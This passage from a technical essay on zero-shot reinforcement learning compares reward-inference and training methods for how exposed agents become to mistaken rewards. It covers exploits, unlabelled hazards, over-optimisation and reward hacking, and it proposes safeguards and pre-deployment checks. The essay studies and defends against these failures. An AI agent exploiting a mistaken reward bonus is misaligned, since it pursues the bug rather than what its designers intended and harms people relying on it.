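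$$J(z) = (1-\gamma)\,W_z^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[B(s,a)\,(r(s,a)-\bar r)\big].$$

The labels still enter only through the average of $B$ times the reward, as in standard forward-backward inference, so a bonus that the features miss doesn't affect $J$ either. The practical algorithm also passes the weights through a function that keeps them positive, which may restore some of the missing detail. But ZOL seems mostly to correct a different problem, which is that after imperfect pretraining, the policy labelled $z_r$ may not be the model's best policy for the inferred reward.

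ZOL raised the average return in the locomotion and navigation tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, about 6%. On OGBench, Asadulaev and colleagues report a rise in success rate from 45% to 47%, while Tu and colleagues found no average gain over least squares (40.2% against 40.8%). Asadulaev and colleagues also found that too many search steps slightly lowered the return, which they suggest is due to over-optimisation. Because all their rewards were correct, this over-optimisation would be a small Goodhart effect inside the agent, like the one overestimated action values can cause.

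### Training on more realistic tasks

Pretraining normally uses task vectors drawn uniformly at random, which can waste much of the training. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, describe each policy by its discounted total of features, $\psi^\pi$, so that its return on task $z$ is $(\psi^\pi)^\top z$. They prove that for random task vectors of length 1, the variance of returns across policies is on average

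$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^d \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of $\psi^\pi$ along its principal directions. The sum is the total variation in behaviour, and the environment limits how large it can be. If it is 10, the average variance is 0.2 with 50 features and 0.01 with 1,000. Good and bad policies then have almost the same return on a typical training task, and noise hides the difference.

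To fix this, they take task vectors from the data. They cut recorded trajectories into stretches of random length and compute the discounted sum of the features over each stretch. They then fit a distribution to these vectors and train on tasks drawn from it. This improved average performance by 20% across seven kinds of features and three simulated robots. The performance of agents trained in the usual way dropped sharply as the number of features grew, while that of agents trained on the new tasks stayed fairly stable up to 1,000 features.

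Bendib and colleagues attribute the failure of agents with many features to poor training, while Tu and colleagues attribute it to inference. Inference must be the larger problem in the maze test by Tu and colleagues, because BLS succeeded 80% of the time and least squares 9% with the same 500-feature policies. Poor training may still be the main cause elsewhere.

With successor features, changing the training tasks does not change the feature map, so the agent infers the same reward from the same labels and ignores the same reward bugs. However, the agent gets better at behaviour that resembles the data. If the data include a robot dragging its hind legs, the agent will probably do this more skilfully when a mistaken reward favours it; otherwise, the agent may get little practice at dragging its legs. Bendib and colleagues warn that their method may neglect behaviour that is feasible but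 rare in the data, and this applies equally to unusual behaviour that a user wants.

Better training tasks also can't recover rewards that the features can't express. Recovering those rewards requires more features or a finer encoding, such as Ollivier's two-stage scheme.

### Predicted effects on wrong rewards

The table lists each method's main effect and measured gain, followed by our untested predictions for three kinds of reward. A narrow exploit is a mistaken bonus at a few states, a narrow hazard is a correct penalty at a few states, and a broad mistake is one that the features represent well, such as a reversed sign.

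| Method | Error it mainly reduces | Measured gain with correct rewards | Predicted: narrow exploits | Predicted: narrow hazards | Predicted: broad mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | Neglect of rare high rewards | 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward features, 32.6% to 45.3% with TD-JEPA | More exposed | Little help | Little change |
| One-step forward-backward | Unstable training | 24% on average | Less exposed if distant, perhaps more if near | Avoided if the features express them | Little change |
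| ReLA and LoLA | Projection error and a poor choice of policy | Mixed, with some losses | More exposed if the search finds them | Safer after trial and error | Somewhat more exposed |
| ZOL | Poor match between task vector and policy | About 6% in locomotion and navigation | Little change | Little change | Somewhat more exposed |
| Behavioural task sampling | Poorly trained policies | 20% on average | More exposed if the data resemble them | Little change | Somewhat more exposed |
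| More features | Projection error | Unreliable with least squares | More exposed | Safer | Little change |

The removal claim fits BLS best. If the other predictions are right, a higher benchmark score alone is weak evidence about whether an agent has become easier to mislead. The one-step method has one of the largest measured gains in the table, but it could resist some exploits better than a perfect optimiser would.

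None of the methods reduces the harm from a broad mistake, and any gain in competence can only help the agent pursue it.

### Building protection in on purpose

If better inference removes an accidental safeguard, designers could deliberately build one into the task vector, which is a convenient place for it. For example, they could make the agent cautious when it is unsure of the reward.

OpTI-BFM, the method from Rupf and colleagues in which the agent collects its own reward labels, already measures that uncertainty. It keeps an estimate $\hat z$ of the task vector and a matrix $V$ that adds up the features of the states it has labelled. It then chooses

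$$z_t = \arg\max_z\; \psi(s_t,z)^\top \hat z + \beta\,\|\psi(s_t,z)\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

The first term is the estimated return. The second is large when the policy would visit states whose features the labels barely cover, so the agent seeks out states where the reward is uncertain. In tests on three simulated robots, the method needed five episodes to match an agent that had 50,000 labels. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses almost the same formula for rewards that a user can't write down in advance, such as direct human feedback, and tests it in a small gridworld.

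A cautious agent would subtract the uncertainty term instead. On the ring, this gives little protection against an unlabelled hazard. Suppose the agent has three features, and each state except $s=0$ has one label. The agent moves away from $s=0$ only if $\beta$ exceeds about 5.5. With 100 labels at each of the other states, $\beta$ would have to exceed 55. The formula treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so labels at other states lower the estimated uncertainty at $s=0$, even though it has no label.

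More labels can't reveal a mistake in the supplied reward either. If a bug gives the same bonus every time, the agent becomes certain of the bonus. To be cautious about the true reward, the agent needs information from outside the labels, such as which situations the designer had in mind, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work on inverse reward design.

Training on many correct rewards could also provide such information. Grigsby and colleagues compare zero-shot agents with meta-reinforcement learning agents, which train on a range of reward functions and learn to expect similar ones. These agents might respond less to a reward unlike any they trained on. However, an unfamiliar reward may specify a new task rather than be a mistake, and Grigsby and colleagues propose a hybrid designed to handle unfamiliar rewards.

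Designers can also limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from the data. ZOL already penalises the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions the policy visits and those in the data. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same divergence to prevent reward hacking, whereas ZOL uses it to keep the return estimate reliable. Asadulaev and colleagues found that a large penalty can lower returns when the reward is correct, but a designer who distrusted the reward might accept that loss. The penalty would have no effect on the ring, where every pretrained policy departs equally far from evenly spread data.

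Another safeguard is a bonus for acting randomly, which would make the agent act more randomly when the inferred reward is nearly flat than when it is steep. Tu and colleagues cite soft forward-backward representations, by Marco Bagatella and colleagues (2026), as an extension of these models to more general objectives. Reward plus a randomness bonus is one such objective.

Suppose an agent on the ring maximises its average reward plus 0.5 times the entropy of how its time is distributed across the states. It then spends time in each state in proportion to $e^{\hat r/0.5}$. The table shows the true reward per step for three-feature agents with and without this entropy bonus, and for an agent that has the bonus and infers the supplied reward exactly.

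| Supplied reward | Three features, no entropy bonus | Three features, entropy bonus | Exact inference, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cosine | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mistaken bonus of 3 at $s=4$ | 1 | 0.24 | −0.57 |
| Real penalty of 3 at $s=0$ | −2 | −0.34 | 0.49 |

The entropy bonus lowers performance by 0.30 when the reward is correct, but it greatly reduces the harm from the hazard that is blurred in the features and somewhat reduces the harm from the exploit when inference is exact. The designer can change the strength of the bonus without retraining the features, which isn't possible with projection error, although the policies would have to cover a range of strengths.

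### Checks before deployment

Checks before deployment could take less work than any of these changes. After inferring the task vector, a program can compare the supplied and inferred rewards at every labelled state and show a person the largest differences. On the ring, the largest difference is at $s=4$ with the mistaken bonus and at $s=0$ with the real penalty, and its size is 1.88 in both cases, with opposite signs. The person can then correct the bug in the first case and stop the agent from entering the hole in the second.

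Comparing the policies that different inference rules select is less reliable. With the mistaken bonus, least squares sends the three-feature agent to $s=0$ and BLS without a trust region sends it to $s=4$, so the disagreement is a sign of a problem. With the real penalty, least squares, BLS and exponential weighting all send the agent into the hole, so the comparison shows no disagreement. A trial run in a simulator would reveal the error, because the agent would receive a reward of $-2$ per step where its model predicted about $-0.1$.

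An agent that infers its task from a fixed set of labels can easily correct a mistake by running another regression on new labels. An agent that learns the reward as it acts must also forget the old labels. Rupf and colleagues gradually changed the target speed of a simulated walker after 10,000 steps. The agent had trouble following the change when it weighted all its labels equally, and did better when it gave older ones less weight. If it discounted old labels too quickly, it could settle on poor behaviour because it never became certain enough of the task.

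Comparing the supplied and inferred rewards would miss a reversed sign, because the two rewards agree at every state. A simulator test that checked only the reward would also miss it, because the agent would receive exactly what its model predicted, so someone would have to watch what the agent does to find the error.
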